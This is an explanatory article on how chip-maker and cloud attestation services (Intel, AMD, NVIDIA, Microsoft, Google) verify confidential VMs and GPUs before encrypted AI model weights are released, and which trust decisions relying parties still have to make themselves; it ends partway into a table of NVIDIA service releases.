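# Hosted attestation verifiers from chip makers and cloud providers, and the trust placed in them

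## What an attestation verifier does

Confidential computing runs software on someone else's machine while preventing that machine's operator from reading or changing it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the operator and can prove which code it holds by means of a signed report. In cloud data centres, the usual form is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Remote attestation is the procedure for producing the signed report and checking it from a distance, and the verifier is whoever checks it.

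Customers can check attestation reports themselves, but many rely on services run by Intel, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google. Whether those customers have verified anything independently depends on what the services do with a report and how much of the decision they leave to the customer.

Suppose a company has trained an expensive AI model and wants to run it in a data centre that it rents but does not control. The model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company copies the weights to the data centre in encrypted form and keeps the key. It will release the key only to a confidential VM that runs software the company has approved and has an NVIDIA GPU in its own protected mode. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST written with Intel, describes a working prototype of a very similar setup, which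 uses a TDX machine on Microsoft's cloud and no GPU.

The company cannot see the machine. The VM asking for the key may be the approved one, or it may be a near-copy started by the data centre's operator, which can send the same request but writes the decrypted weights to disk.

### The roles

The standard names for the participants come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document defines each role by what it produces and consumes.

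The attester is the system that must prove its state, here the VM and its GPU. It produces evidence, a signed set of claims about its identity and measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, recorded as the machine loads it. The verifier appraises the evidence and reports the result. The relying party acts on that result; in the example, it is the key broker, a program that decides whether to release keys from the company's key store.

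A verifier needs outside information to check an attestation. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches that a signing key belongs to a genuine device, so Intel endorses the processor and NVIDIA endorses the GPU. A reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect from approved components. NVIDIA does this for its own driver and firmware. The company, or whoever built the VM for it, has to supply the measurements for the software inside the VM, because chip makers don't know what the company meant to run.

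One organisation can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA endorses its GPUs, publishes their reference values and runs a verifier. A relying party can also be its own verifier.

### From nonce to key

The exchange opens with a nonce, a fresh random number that the attester must include in its signed evidence. Without one, the operator could record good evidence from an uncompromised VM and replay it later for a different machine. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at the two chip makers, describes a design in which software in the VM fetches a nonce from Intel's verifier and passes it on to the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and that the device may have recorded the signed values long before.

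The VM also creates a key pair and includes the public key, or a hash of it, in the data the processor will sign, because the last step of the exchange requires this.

Evidence then comes from the processor and the GPU. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the VM requests a hardware report of its measurements and security attributes. A small protected program on the same host, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report originated on that host and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote. The GPU driver collects a separate report from the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, that report covers firmware, hardware configuration, driver microcode, and the GPU's state both at start-up and while running. The company needs evidence from both because a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own.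 According to Intel (2026), trust in the GPU rests on the confidential VM, which exchanges keys with the GPU and sends it data over an encrypted channel.

The verifier checks the signature on each report, follows the certificates up to a root certificate from the manufacturer, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. It also compares the platform's patch levels with the current ones. Those levels describe part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

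Passing these checks does not show which program is running inside the VM, so the near-copy that steals weights would pass. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg's *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* arranges attestation in levels. A valid signature from a genuine, up-to-date TEE reaches only the first, at which the company no longer has to trust the host's own software. The second level adds the VM's firmware, the third its kernel (the core of the operating system), and the fourth the rest of the operating system and the applications. The processor's launch measurement normally stops at the firmware, so someone has to build extra machinery to reach the third and fourth levels. The company needs the fourth level to know that its own program will receive the key.

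Reaching those levels requires comparing measurements with reference values. The simplest comparison tests for equality, such as whether two hashes match. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a verifier to check whether a value falls within a range or belongs to a set of accepted values, and to check one claim against another. For the GPU, the verifier fetches two signed lists of expected measurements from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the card's firmware, and checks each list's signature and version before using it.

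A policy turns these comparisons into an outcome. It might require one exact measurement for the VM, a minimum patch level and a GPU with debugging switched off. The verifier applies one policy to the evidence, and the relying party applies a second, which is easy to neglect, to the verifier's findings. Intel's *Attestation patterns* page states that the company's service returns a token unless an error occurs, even if the evidence matches none of the customer's policies. The token lists which policies matched and which did not. A broker that gave the key to any machine with a validly signed Intel token would therefore also give it to machines that failed the customer's policies.

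The attestation token is the verifier's signed statement of its findings, usually a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed claims on the web. In the combined procedure that Intel offers today, two verifiers contribute to one token. Intel's service appraises the processor's quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, checks the certificate for NVIDIA's reply and embeds NVIDIA's findings in its own token. A sample that Intel published in June 2026 has separate entries for each GPU that record, among other things, whether the nonce and measurements matched, whether the report's signature was valid and whether each certificate was still valid. A single true-or-false value summarizes the results for all the GPUs in the request.

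Key release is the last step, which Bartock and colleagues describe in detail. The VM sends the token to the key broker, which compares the token's values with its own release policy. If they match, the broker requests the model key from the key management system, which applies its own policy too. The broker encrypts the model key with a new symmetric key, then encrypts the symmetric key with the VM's public key, which it takes from the token. Someone who copied the token in transit and presented it as their own could not read the reply, because they would lack the matching private key. The VM decrypts the symmetric key, then the model key, then the weights. When a GPU is also used, the broker described by Yeluri and colleagues releases the key only after both the processor and the GPU have passed attestation. If no key arrives, the application exits.

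### Two routes for the result

In the walk-through, the VM obtained the token and carried it to the broker. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because a citizen likewise applies to an issuing authority once and then shows the passport at any border. The VM cannot alter the token, because the verifier signed it, but it can keep the token and present it to several relying parties. The broker never has to contact the verifier, because it needs only the verifier's public key and some assurance that the token is recent, since the VM may have changed after the token was issued. An expiry time and a second nonce from the broker both help with that, though the nonce adds another round trip.

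The alternative is the background-check model, in which the VM sends its raw evidence to the broker, which forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer contacts a university about an applicant's degree. The broker does not interpret the evidence, so it needs no software to read it. It chooses the verifier and can judge the age of the answer from when it passed on the nonce. But it must be able to reach the verifier whenever a VM asks for a key, and it sees evidence that may identify the particular device.

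Both models are in use. The NIST prototype follows the passport model, and Google Cloud does too when a customer uses the Google Cloud verifier with Confidential Space, Google's packaged environment for confidential workloads. Intel's service supports either model. In both models, the verifier does the same work and the broker relies on the verifier's signature.

### Verdicts and collateral

Attestation evidence is hard to read, which helps explain why customers leave the job to someone else. Every kind of TEE has its own report format, and clouds wrap the reports in their own formats. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustMee* that Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX, SEV-SNP and Microsoft's versions of the two as four separate platforms. The code that parses these reports also handles data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in that code can compromise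 the whole verifier. A conference slide from Intel (2024) lists the possible operators of a verifier: the cloud provider, the application's vendor, an independent service, or the customer using Intel's software library.

Chip makers and cloud providers run two kinds of attestation service. Some accept evidence and return a verdict. Others supply only collateral: the certificates, revocation data, patch-level data and reference values that any verifier must fetch before reaching a verdict.

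| Service | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Processor and GPU evidence | Verdict, as a signed token |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | GPU evidence | Verdict, as a signed token |
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | TEE evidence | Verdict, as a signed token |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Evidence from Google's confidential environments | Verdict, as a signed token |
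| AMD Key Distribution System | Product name, chip identifier, patch levels | Certificates and revocation lists |
| Intel Provisioning Certification Service | Requests for platform and product data | Certificates, patch-level data and revocation lists |
| NVIDIA Reference Integrity Manifest Service | Request for a particular manifest | Signed reference values |
| NVIDIA certificate revocation service | Query about a certificate | Its current status |

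A request to AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) names a chip and a set of patch levels, and the service returns a certificate, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). AMD never receives the VM's measurements, so it cannot evaluate them. According to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* page, the verifier is responsible for comparing the patch levels in the report with those in the certificate. Intel's provisioning service is similar, and according to Intel's guide, any party may verify a quote and decide what to check.

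NVIDIA runs both verdict services and collateral services. Its *Architecture Overview* separates the remote attestation service, which compares evidence with reference values, from two others, one that hosts those values and one that reports on certificates. A customer can replace the attestation service with a verifier on its own machines and still use the other two. Hosted verdict services depend on collateral too. Google's, for example, collects endorsements directly from the hardware vendors.

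### Three powers of whoever runs a verifier

A verifier's operator can issue false approvals. A relying party accepts a verifier by storing its public key, or the certificate of an authority above it, and then accepts any token with a valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice that one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party that may justify the choice. In their terms, storing the key is a choice to trust the verifier. Anyone who controls the signing key, whether the operator, an employee or an intruder, can issue a favourable token for a machine that failed every check, or for no machine at all. In the example, the forger could put their own public key in the token, and the broker would wrap the model key for them.

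A verifier's operator also decides what counts as acceptable, and it can use this power without forging anything. Google Cloud, for instance, maintains its own reference values and appraisal policies for each of its confidential environments. If an operator keeps accepting a GPU driver that the company considers unsafe, the company's weights end up on a machine it would have rejected, even though every signature is genuine. How much the relying party can correct for this depends on what the token contains. The broker can apply stricter rules of its own if the token lists driver versions and individual measurements, but not if it contains only a pass or fail.

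The third power is to refuse or fail to return a result. Birkholz and colleagues count an unreachable verifier among the ways the passport model can break down, and by default a relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until an authentic result arrives, so a missing result has the same effect as a negative one. In Intel's combined procedure, an outage or timeout at NVIDIA's service means that Intel issues no token for the processor either, and the nonce can expire if the delay is long enough. Under its terms, Intel also does not offer Trust Authority to customers residing in the People's Republic of China. A company that cannot get a result, for either reason, keeps its weights secret but cannot run its model.

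## Certificates and revocation lists from AMD and Intel

Every verifier of processor evidence, whoever runs it, depends on the collateral that AMD and Intel publish. Both companies decide which keys count as genuine, and Intel also rates how well patched each platform is, but neither returns a verdict through the services that publish this collateral.

### AMD's certificate for one chip at one patch level

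An AMD processor normally signs its SEV-SNP reports with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the chip's built-in security processor derives this key from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its own bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. An update that raises any of these version numbers gives the chip a new key, which needs a new certificate. A report from a chip with old firmware will not verify against the certificate for newer firmware, so a host that has skipped an update cannot appear patched.

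The verifier requests the certificate from AMD's Key Distribution System (KDS), filling in most of the request from the report. The table below shows a request for a processor in AMD's Milan family. The chip identifier comes from a real April 2025 request documented by the IETF, and the patch levels are illustrative.

| Part of the request | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `product_name` | The processor's family and model numbers | Milan |
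| `hwID` | Chip identifier in the report | 3ac3fe21…8b006b5d (128 digits) |
| `blSPL` | Patch level of the bootloader | 4 |
| `teeSPL` | Patch level of the security processor's operating system | 0 |
| `snpSPL` | Patch level of the SEV-SNP firmware | 22 |
| `ucodeSPL` | Patch level of the microcode | 213 |

AMD's newer Turin processors have a 16-digit identifier and a fifth patch level. According to AMD, the KDS generates a new VCEK certificate for each request, backdates it by a day in case the customer's clock differs from AMD's, and makes it valid for seven years. The certificate contains the VCEK's public key, the chip identifier and the patch levels.

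An intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key, signs the VCEK certificate, and the AMD Root Key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Each product family has its own pair of keys, except Siena, which shares Genoa's. A separate request to the KDS returns both keys' certificates. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root, confirms that the chip identifier and patch levels in the VCEK certificate match those in the report, and then uses the VCEK to check the report's signature. The verifier should already have a copy of AMD's root certificate from a source it trusts. Otherwise, a dishonest host could supply a complete and consistent chain that ends in a root certificate the host created.

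The patch levels in the request are easy to get wrong. The IETF's example omits them all, and the KDS treats a missing level as zero. It therefore returns a valid AMD certificate for the key that the chip would use if all its firmware were at level zero. That certificate would not verify a report from the same chip with current firmware.

The KDS issues certificates for old patch levels as well as new ones, so a valid chain shows which firmware the chip reported, but not whether that firmware is safe. AMD attaches no status such as "out of date", so the company in the running example has to choose its own minimum for each level. AMD also lets customers request certificates for patch levels higher than those of any released firmware, so that they have them ready when an update arrives. The same specification lists a request above the "latest" level as an error, so AMD presumably raises the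 "latest" level before it ships the firmware.

AMD publishes a revocation list for each product family, but the list cannot single out one chip. Under the internet standard that AMD follows, a revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. The list can name the family's intermediate certificate, and revoking that would invalidate every processor in the family. AMD could instead stop issuing certificates for a suspect chip, but those it had already issued would remain valid for up to seven years. To reject the chip sooner, a verifier needs its own list of chip identifiers.

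### One key for a whole cloud

SEV-SNP also supports a signing key that does not belong to a particular chip, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). In Amazon's cloud, machines that one customer rents whole sign with a VCEK, and machines that several customers share sign with a VLEK, according to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*. According to enclaive, a vendor of confidential computing software, Microsoft's and Google's clouds use the VCEK, and a field in the attestation report indicates which key signed it.

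A VLEK is derived from a 256-bit seed that AMD holds. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate seed for each combination of cloud provider and product family. The provider loads key material derived from its seed into its processors. All of its processors in one family can then sign with the same key if their patch levels match. The certificate contains the provider's name where a VCEK certificate would have the chip identifier. It leads to the same AMD root through a different intermediate key, which has its own revocation list. VLEK certificates also have the serial number zero. Providers share the intermediate for each product family, so revoking it would affect every cloud that uses VLEKs on that family.

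The company with the secret weights can learn from the certificate that the report comes from some Milan processor in Amazon's cloud, but not which one. It therefore cannot use the certificate to restrict its model to particular machines, refuse a chip it distrusts, or notice that two reports came from the same chip. Anyone who extracted the key from one processor could sign reports as any other processor that shares it.

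A VCEK certificate identifies a chip but not its owner, so a processor that an attacker bought and set up at home has a certificate as valid as that of a processor in a guarded data centre. A VLEK certificate ties the signature to a provider that AMD has dealt with, but the customer still has to trust that provider to load the key only into machines it controls. A VLEK is also more private, because the provider requests its certificate from AMD and passes it on to the customer, whereas every request for a VCEK certificate tells AMD which chip someone is about to check.

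### Intel's longer chain

On Intel machines, the quoting enclave generates an attestation key to sign quotes. According to a developer guide from Intel (2024), the provisioning certification enclave, another small Intel program on the host, then signs a statement that links this key to the quoting enclave. It signs with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to the platform and its patch levels. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, which chains through one of Intel's two intermediate authorities to a single root. The root is named after SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, but also serves TDX.

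Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) supplies the PCK certificate, usually to the server's operator. The request contains an encrypted platform identifier and the platform's patch levels, and Intel returns the certificate for the best-patched level that the platform meets. A server with several processors must also send Intel a manifest containing root keys that the platform has established. Intel confirms that the processors are genuine and unrevoked, and derives the public half of the PCK from the root keys. It then keeps or discards the root keys, depending on how the operator registered the server. The certificate records whether Intel kept them, and Intel's appraisal software lets a relying party reject platforms for which it did.

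A verifier must also confirm that the program that created the attestation key is an approved quoting enclave. The PCS publishes the enclave's identity for this check: a hash that identifies its signer, a product number, the required attributes, and a list of versions with a status for each. In a sample from Intel's documentation, version 6 is up to date, and versions 5, 4, 2 and 1 are out of date. Another organisation may write and sign its own quoting enclave, and a verifier that relies on that enclave's quotes must trust that organisation.

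Intel publishes a revocation list for each intermediate authority. These lists are finer-grained than AMD's because they can name individual PCK certificates. Intel updated them in November 2025 in response to TEE.fail, an academic attack in which researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes. But a revocation has no effect on a verifier until it fetches the updated list, and the sample verification tool that came with the bot kept accepting the quotes because it contained an old copy.

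### How Intel rates a platform

Intel rates patch levels, and AMD's KDS has no equivalent rating. For each type of processor, the PCS publishes a signed file of TCB information that contains a sorted list of levels. Each level has minimum version numbers, a date and a status. For TDX, the version numbers cover the provisioning certification enclave, 16 components shared with SGX, and up to 16 components specific to TDX.

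The verifier works down the list from the top, comparing the platform's numbers with each level's minimums. It stops at the first level where every number is high enough and takes that level's status. A platform that meets none of the levels is unsupported. Intel's sample file for TDX has two levels, which differ only in the version of the provisioning certification enclave they require. The upper level requires version 11 and has the status up to date, while the lower one requires version 5 and is out of date. A platform with version 10 is therefore out of date, and one with version 4 is unsupported. Where a processor supports several versions of the TDX module (Intel's software for managing confidential VMs), the verifier looks up the module's status separately.

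Some of Intel's statuses are more than a pass or fail:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every update that Intel currently enforces |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is current, but the protected software may need defences of its own |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform is current, but the operator may need to change its settings |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks an update that Intel enforces |
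| Revoked | The platform is not trustworthy |

Two more statuses combine a need for configuration with one of the other problems. The file can also list the security advisories behind a status. The relying party still decides whether to accept a machine that needs configuration, or one that lacks a fix for a minor flaw.

### One quote, two statuses

A quote's status can change after the platform signs it, even though the quote itself stays the same, because the verifier reads the status from Intel's current file. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, version 1.5.16 of the TDX module met the requirements of the August 2025 round of updates for fourth-generation Xeon processors. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed further flaws in the module, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, and raised the requirement to version 1.5.24. A quote produced the day before by such a server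 running version 1.5.16 would have been up to date then and out of date afterwards.

That holds only for a verifier that requests Intel's "early" data. Anyone who keeps the default setting, "standard", gets the new requirement 12 months later, on 10 February 2027. Until then, two verifiers can check the same quote on the same day, both with authentic and unexpired data from Intel, and reach different results. Intel justifies grace periods by saying that an immediate change could cut off a large share of a relying party's users, whose machines still lack the update. But a customer on the default setting can keep accepting a machine for a year after its flaws become public.

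The delay used to be much shorter. Beekman (2025) reports in *Act now* that Intel's valid files were once at most six weeks apart, then up to six months apart after an update in March 2024, and 12 months apart after the one in November 2024. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products, but Intel's own schedule confirms the 12-month figure. Beekman complained that a verifier relying only on Intel's root could not tell the valid files apart. If the verifier was given the older file, an infrastructure provider could delay security updates for a year without the customer noticing.

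Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began to publish a signed list of evaluation numbers. Each number identifies one round of updates, and every TCB information file contains the number of its round. A verifier can now check how far behind a file is. It can also request the file for a round between the default and the newest. Scott_R_Intel explains this option in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* for customers whose machines are partway through the updates.

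None of this helps if the verifier ignores the number, so someone has to write a policy for which platforms to accept. Intel's appraisal software supports several kinds. A strict policy accepts only up-to-date platforms and unexpired collateral. A looser one might allow a platform to be out of date for 120 days, require a minimum evaluation number, or reject any platform to which a particular security advisory applies. Policies based on advisories were less reliable until a fix in late 2025, because Intel's verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module from its list. The omission didn't affect the platform's reported status, but a customer who accepted out-of-date platforms except those with a specific TDX module flaw might have accepted one with that flaw.

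Intel's guide says that in a public cloud, the provider should write the policy for the platform and the customer should understand and accept it. A customer who accepts the policy without reading it lets the provider decide how old the provider's patches may be.

Intel also rated certain processors incorrectly for nearly three months in 2025. Its early data required a firmware update for the best status, when a lighter microcode update should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed the error to an implementation oversight. After Intel corrected the data, operators needed new PCK certificates, and anyone who kept local copies had to refresh them.

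A processor can lose its good status because of age alone, even if no one has found a flaw in it. When a product reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities. From the next round of updates, such platforms can't get a positive result under Intel's newest data. Regular updates end earlier, and Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee.

### What the manufacturers control and what they cannot see

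AMD and Intel can each certify any key. If either issued a certificate for a key that existed outside any chip, whether by mistake, under pressure or after a break-in, reports signed with that key would pass every check in the certificate chain. Running its own verifier would not protect a customer from this, because that verifier would rely on the same root certificates.

AMD and Intel can also withhold what a verifier needs. Intel's service does not provide certificates for unrecognised or revoked processors, or for patch levels below its supported minimum. AMD's service returns an error for an unknown chip. A refusal by Intel could disrupt verification sooner than one by AMD. A verifier that already holds an AMD VCEK certificate can use it for years, provided that the chip's firmware stays the same. Intel's sample TCB files are due for replacement a month after they are issued, and a strict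 verifier rejects quotes once its copy has expired.

AMD and Intel learn little about what the customer is doing. A request for a certificate identifies a chip or a platform, and a request for Intel's TCB information reveals only the type of processor. Neither manufacturer receives the VM's measurements, so the customer or its verifier must judge the software. In a security review of TDX, Google says that customers may delegate verification to an outside service but "must ultimately own that decision."

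## NVIDIA's GPU verification services

NVIDIA supplies both the collateral for verifying its GPUs and a service that verifies them. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) returns a "signed pass or fail report", according to its product terms (NVIDIA, 2026). NRAS uses the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service to get reference values and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service to check whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown.

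NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. When the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) verifies a GPU, the confirmation is independent of the data centre's operator, whom a company with secret model weights has reason to worry about. The confirmation still depends on NVIDIA, which is the endorser, reference value provider and verifier.

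### How NRAS appraises a GPU

According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V2*, a request contains a nonce of 64 hexadecimal characters, the GPU's architecture, and a list of evidence items with their certificates. NRAS checks that the GPU signed the same nonce. If the VM chose the nonce, this check doesn't show the key broker that the report is new, because the VM could submit an old report with its matching nonce. The token includes the nonce, so the broker can check that it matches the one issued for this request by the broker or a verifier it trusts.

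*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU protections, describes how a verifier inside the VM carries out the remaining steps. NRAS tokens have entries for the same checks.

**Report signature.** The GPU signs its report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key, as on an AMD processor. AMD issues a certificate for each new key, whereas an NVIDIA GPU signs the certificate for its own attestation key, using a permanent device identity key. The verifier uses that certificate to check the report's signature and confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

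The GPU's full device certificate chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's root, the GPU's model and the authority that provisioned the GPU. Since a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy.

The verifier checks for revocation by querying the OCSP service about the certificates in the chain. Each query identifies one certificate by its serial number, so NVIDIA can revoke a single GPU, whereas AMD can't revoke a single processor with its revocation lists. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using a GPU with a revoked certificate and obtain a replacement.

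A sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from 11 September 2024, gives a certificate's status as good and is valid for one day. NVIDIA's sample command for requesting it omits the nonce and skips verification of the reply, so a verifier that used the command unchanged would accept a replayed or forged reply. The sample also includes the certificate of the server that signed the reply, which was valid for three years and is marked as exempt from revocation checks. A thief with that server's key could therefore have vouched for revoked certificates until the server's certificate expired, at least to verifiers whose traffic the thief could intercept.

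The GPU's report contains its driver version and the version of its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these to request two manifests. The IETF gives `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` as an example of a driver identifier and `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001` as an example of a VBIOS identifier. The RIM service returns each manifest with a hash, the date of its last update and its format name. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which ends in a separate root that the verifier also keeps locally. The verifier checks this chain, including its revocation status, and then the manifest's signature.

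If the service has no manifest for a version, the appraisal fails. NVIDIA advises customers not to use such a version if the problem persists. NVIDIA can therefore keep a driver out of confidential computing by not publishing a manifest for it.

The verifier combines the two manifests into one list of expected values, then compares each of the report's 64 measurement records with the values allowed for it. The manifests must not both have an active value for the same position, because it would be unclear which one applied. If a measurement doesn't match, the cause can be a wrong setting, altered software, an altered device or an attack. NVIDIA first suggests resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and trying again.

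NRAS signs its findings and returns them. The user, not NRAS, then decides whether to move the GPU to its ready state for confidential work. NVIDIA states that NRAS runs in an attested enclave. That could protect the service from the cloud that hosts it, but NVIDIA would still set the rules inside the enclave.

### What the measurements cover

The name of NVIDIA's driver manifest is misleading, because the manifest covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU's small internal processors. The GPU can measure that firmware because it runs on the GPU, but it does not measure the kernel driver itself, which runs on the CPU inside the VM's operating system. This explanation comes from a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A developer studying NVIDIA's H100 started the thread after compiling and loading a modified kernel driver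 and finding that the GPU still passed verification.

This gap matters for the secret weights. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the kernel driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU, from which all the keys that protect data moving to and from the GPU are derived. The CUDA user-mode driver, which applications use to send work to the GPU, also obtains some of these keys. A tampered driver could therefore leak the weights even while NRAS correctly reported that every GPU measurement matched.

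The company must instead cover the driver with evidence from the processor. For this, the developer suggested the Linux features IMA, which measures files as the system loads them, and dm-verity, which checks a disk against a known hash. In the levels that Scopelliti and colleagues use, this evidence must extend at least to the VM's kernel. It must extend further to cover the CUDA libraries and the company's own application, which the GPU's manifests also leave out.

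Old firmware and drivers can also produce a match, because the verifier looks up the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports. NVIDIA can reject a driver by revoking its manifest's certificate, but the token has no equivalent of Intel's "out of date" status. A company that wants to exclude a driver with a known flaw before NVIDIA does must set its own minimum version.

### Reading a token for several GPUs

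NRAS returns one overall token and a separate token for each device, in a standard format that NVIDIA calls a detached bundle. The overall token contains a SHA-256 hash of each device's claims. A relying party can recompute the hashes to tell whether someone has replaced a failing GPU's claims with those of a healthy one.

The June 2026 sample from Intel has this structure. It covers two Blackwell GPUs, and these are its main entries:

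| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The request as a whole passed |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the manifests |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | Debugging is off |
| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The GPU signed the expected nonce |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | The report's signature is valid |
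| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires in 9999 | Status of the GPU's certificates |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires 8 December 2027 | Status of the driver manifest's certificates |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain` | valid, good, expires 17 October 2027 | Status of the VBIOS manifest's certificates |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | null | No certificate is on hold |
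| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 590.48.01 | Driver version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 97.00.D9.00.35 | VBIOS version |

Every entry after the first appears once for each GPU. The two GPUs have the same nonce but different values of `ueid`, a device identifier, so the relying party can confirm that it has results for two different cards.

Debug status and secure boot describe how the GPU is running. Debug facilities let someone inspect a chip's internal state, so a company with secret weights would want them off. Secure boot lets the GPU's security-critical processors run only firmware with an approved signature.

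In each certificate entry, "valid" is the verifier's finding about the certificate and "good" is the status returned by the OCSP service. Other fields record whether the OCSP response was properly signed and contained the right nonce, and give a reason if NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. The GPU's own certificate expires in the year 9999, so in practice it can fail only if it is revoked. The manifests' certificates expire sooner, and NVIDIA advises installing a newer version when one does. A company that stays on driver 590.48.01 could therefore start to fail attestation in December 2027 without having changed anything, unless NVIDIA renews the manifest first.

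NVIDIA's documentation does not always match the service's behavior. Its *GPU Claims* guide defines `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check`, which is not in the table, as a check that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but both Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass it.

The token does not include the measurements, so a relying party can see that they matched but cannot compare them with the manifests again. When NRAS did the checking, the first version of NVIDIA's claims listed the positions where measurements differed, with the actual and expected values. The guide has no such claims for versions 2.0 and 3.0.

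### Whose policy the overall result applies

Intel's documentation calls the overall result the "primary field to check in policy" for a pass-or-fail decision. NVIDIA's guide defines it only as whether the overall attestation succeeded. The guide does not specify which individual claims must hold for the result to be true, or whether, for example, an enabled debug facility would make it false.

A broker that reads only this field therefore accepts NVIDIA's policy without knowing exactly what it is. The signature proves that NVIDIA reached the verdict, but the broker has checked nothing else about the GPU. It could use the rest of the token to require that debugging is off and secure boot is on, set minimum driver and VBIOS versions, compare the nonce with its own, and reject any certificate whose status it finds unacceptable.

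A relying party would also have to count the GPUs, because the overall result covers only the devices in the request. If a VM has eight GPUs and submits evidence for seven, a true result does not cover the eighth.

NVIDIA lets customers write such rules, but its example is a poor starting point. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* tests only that each device is a GPU and that `measres` is present and true, and leaves out the nonce, the debug status and the versions. `measres` contains the text "success" or "fail", and Rego, the policy's language, treats any defined value other than `false` as true, so "fail" would also pass. A customer who copied the policy would depend on some other part of the software to catch a mismatch. Comparing `measres` with "success" would fix the `measres` test.

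### The certificate-hold change of December 2024

At least one change in NVIDIA's policy has affected which GPUs pass. NVIDIA publishes manifests of reference values for some drivers before their official release, and marks these manifests by putting their certificates on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can later lift. Until late 2024, NRAS accepted these manifests anyway, so a GPU with a pre-release driver could pass.

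Version 3.3 of NRAS, released on 5 December 2024, began requiring clients to opt in if they want to use a pre-release driver, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page. To opt in on any attestation endpoint, a client adds the header `X-NVIDIA-OCSP-ALLOW-CERT-HOLD` to its request with the value `true`. NVIDIA's Python toolkit has a corresponding setting, `NV_ALLOW_HOLD_CERT`, which NVIDIA documents as off by default.

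Suppose the company had been testing its model on a pre-release driver, with a broker that checked only the overall result. The broker would have released the key before the update and refused it afterwards, even though the GPU, the driver and the broker's own rules had not changed. The new behaviour is safer, but NVIDIA could relax a rule in the same way, and this broker would then release the key to machines it had previously refused. That change might go unnoticed for a long time, because there would be no unexpected refusal to make someone look for the cause.

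One weakness of the opt-in is that the sender of the request controls it. In the passport model, the VM obtains the token, so software in the VM can agree to a pre-release driver without asking the broker. The broker can guard against this by reading the individual claims. NRAS fills in `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` when a certificate is on hold, and version 3.0 of the claims also gives a revocation reason for each manifest's certificate. The broker can restore the stricter rule by rejecting any token with a warning.

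### Releases since 2023

The main changes to NRAS up to the newest release on NVIDIA's list are these:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2023 | 1.0 | First general release, for H100 GPUs |
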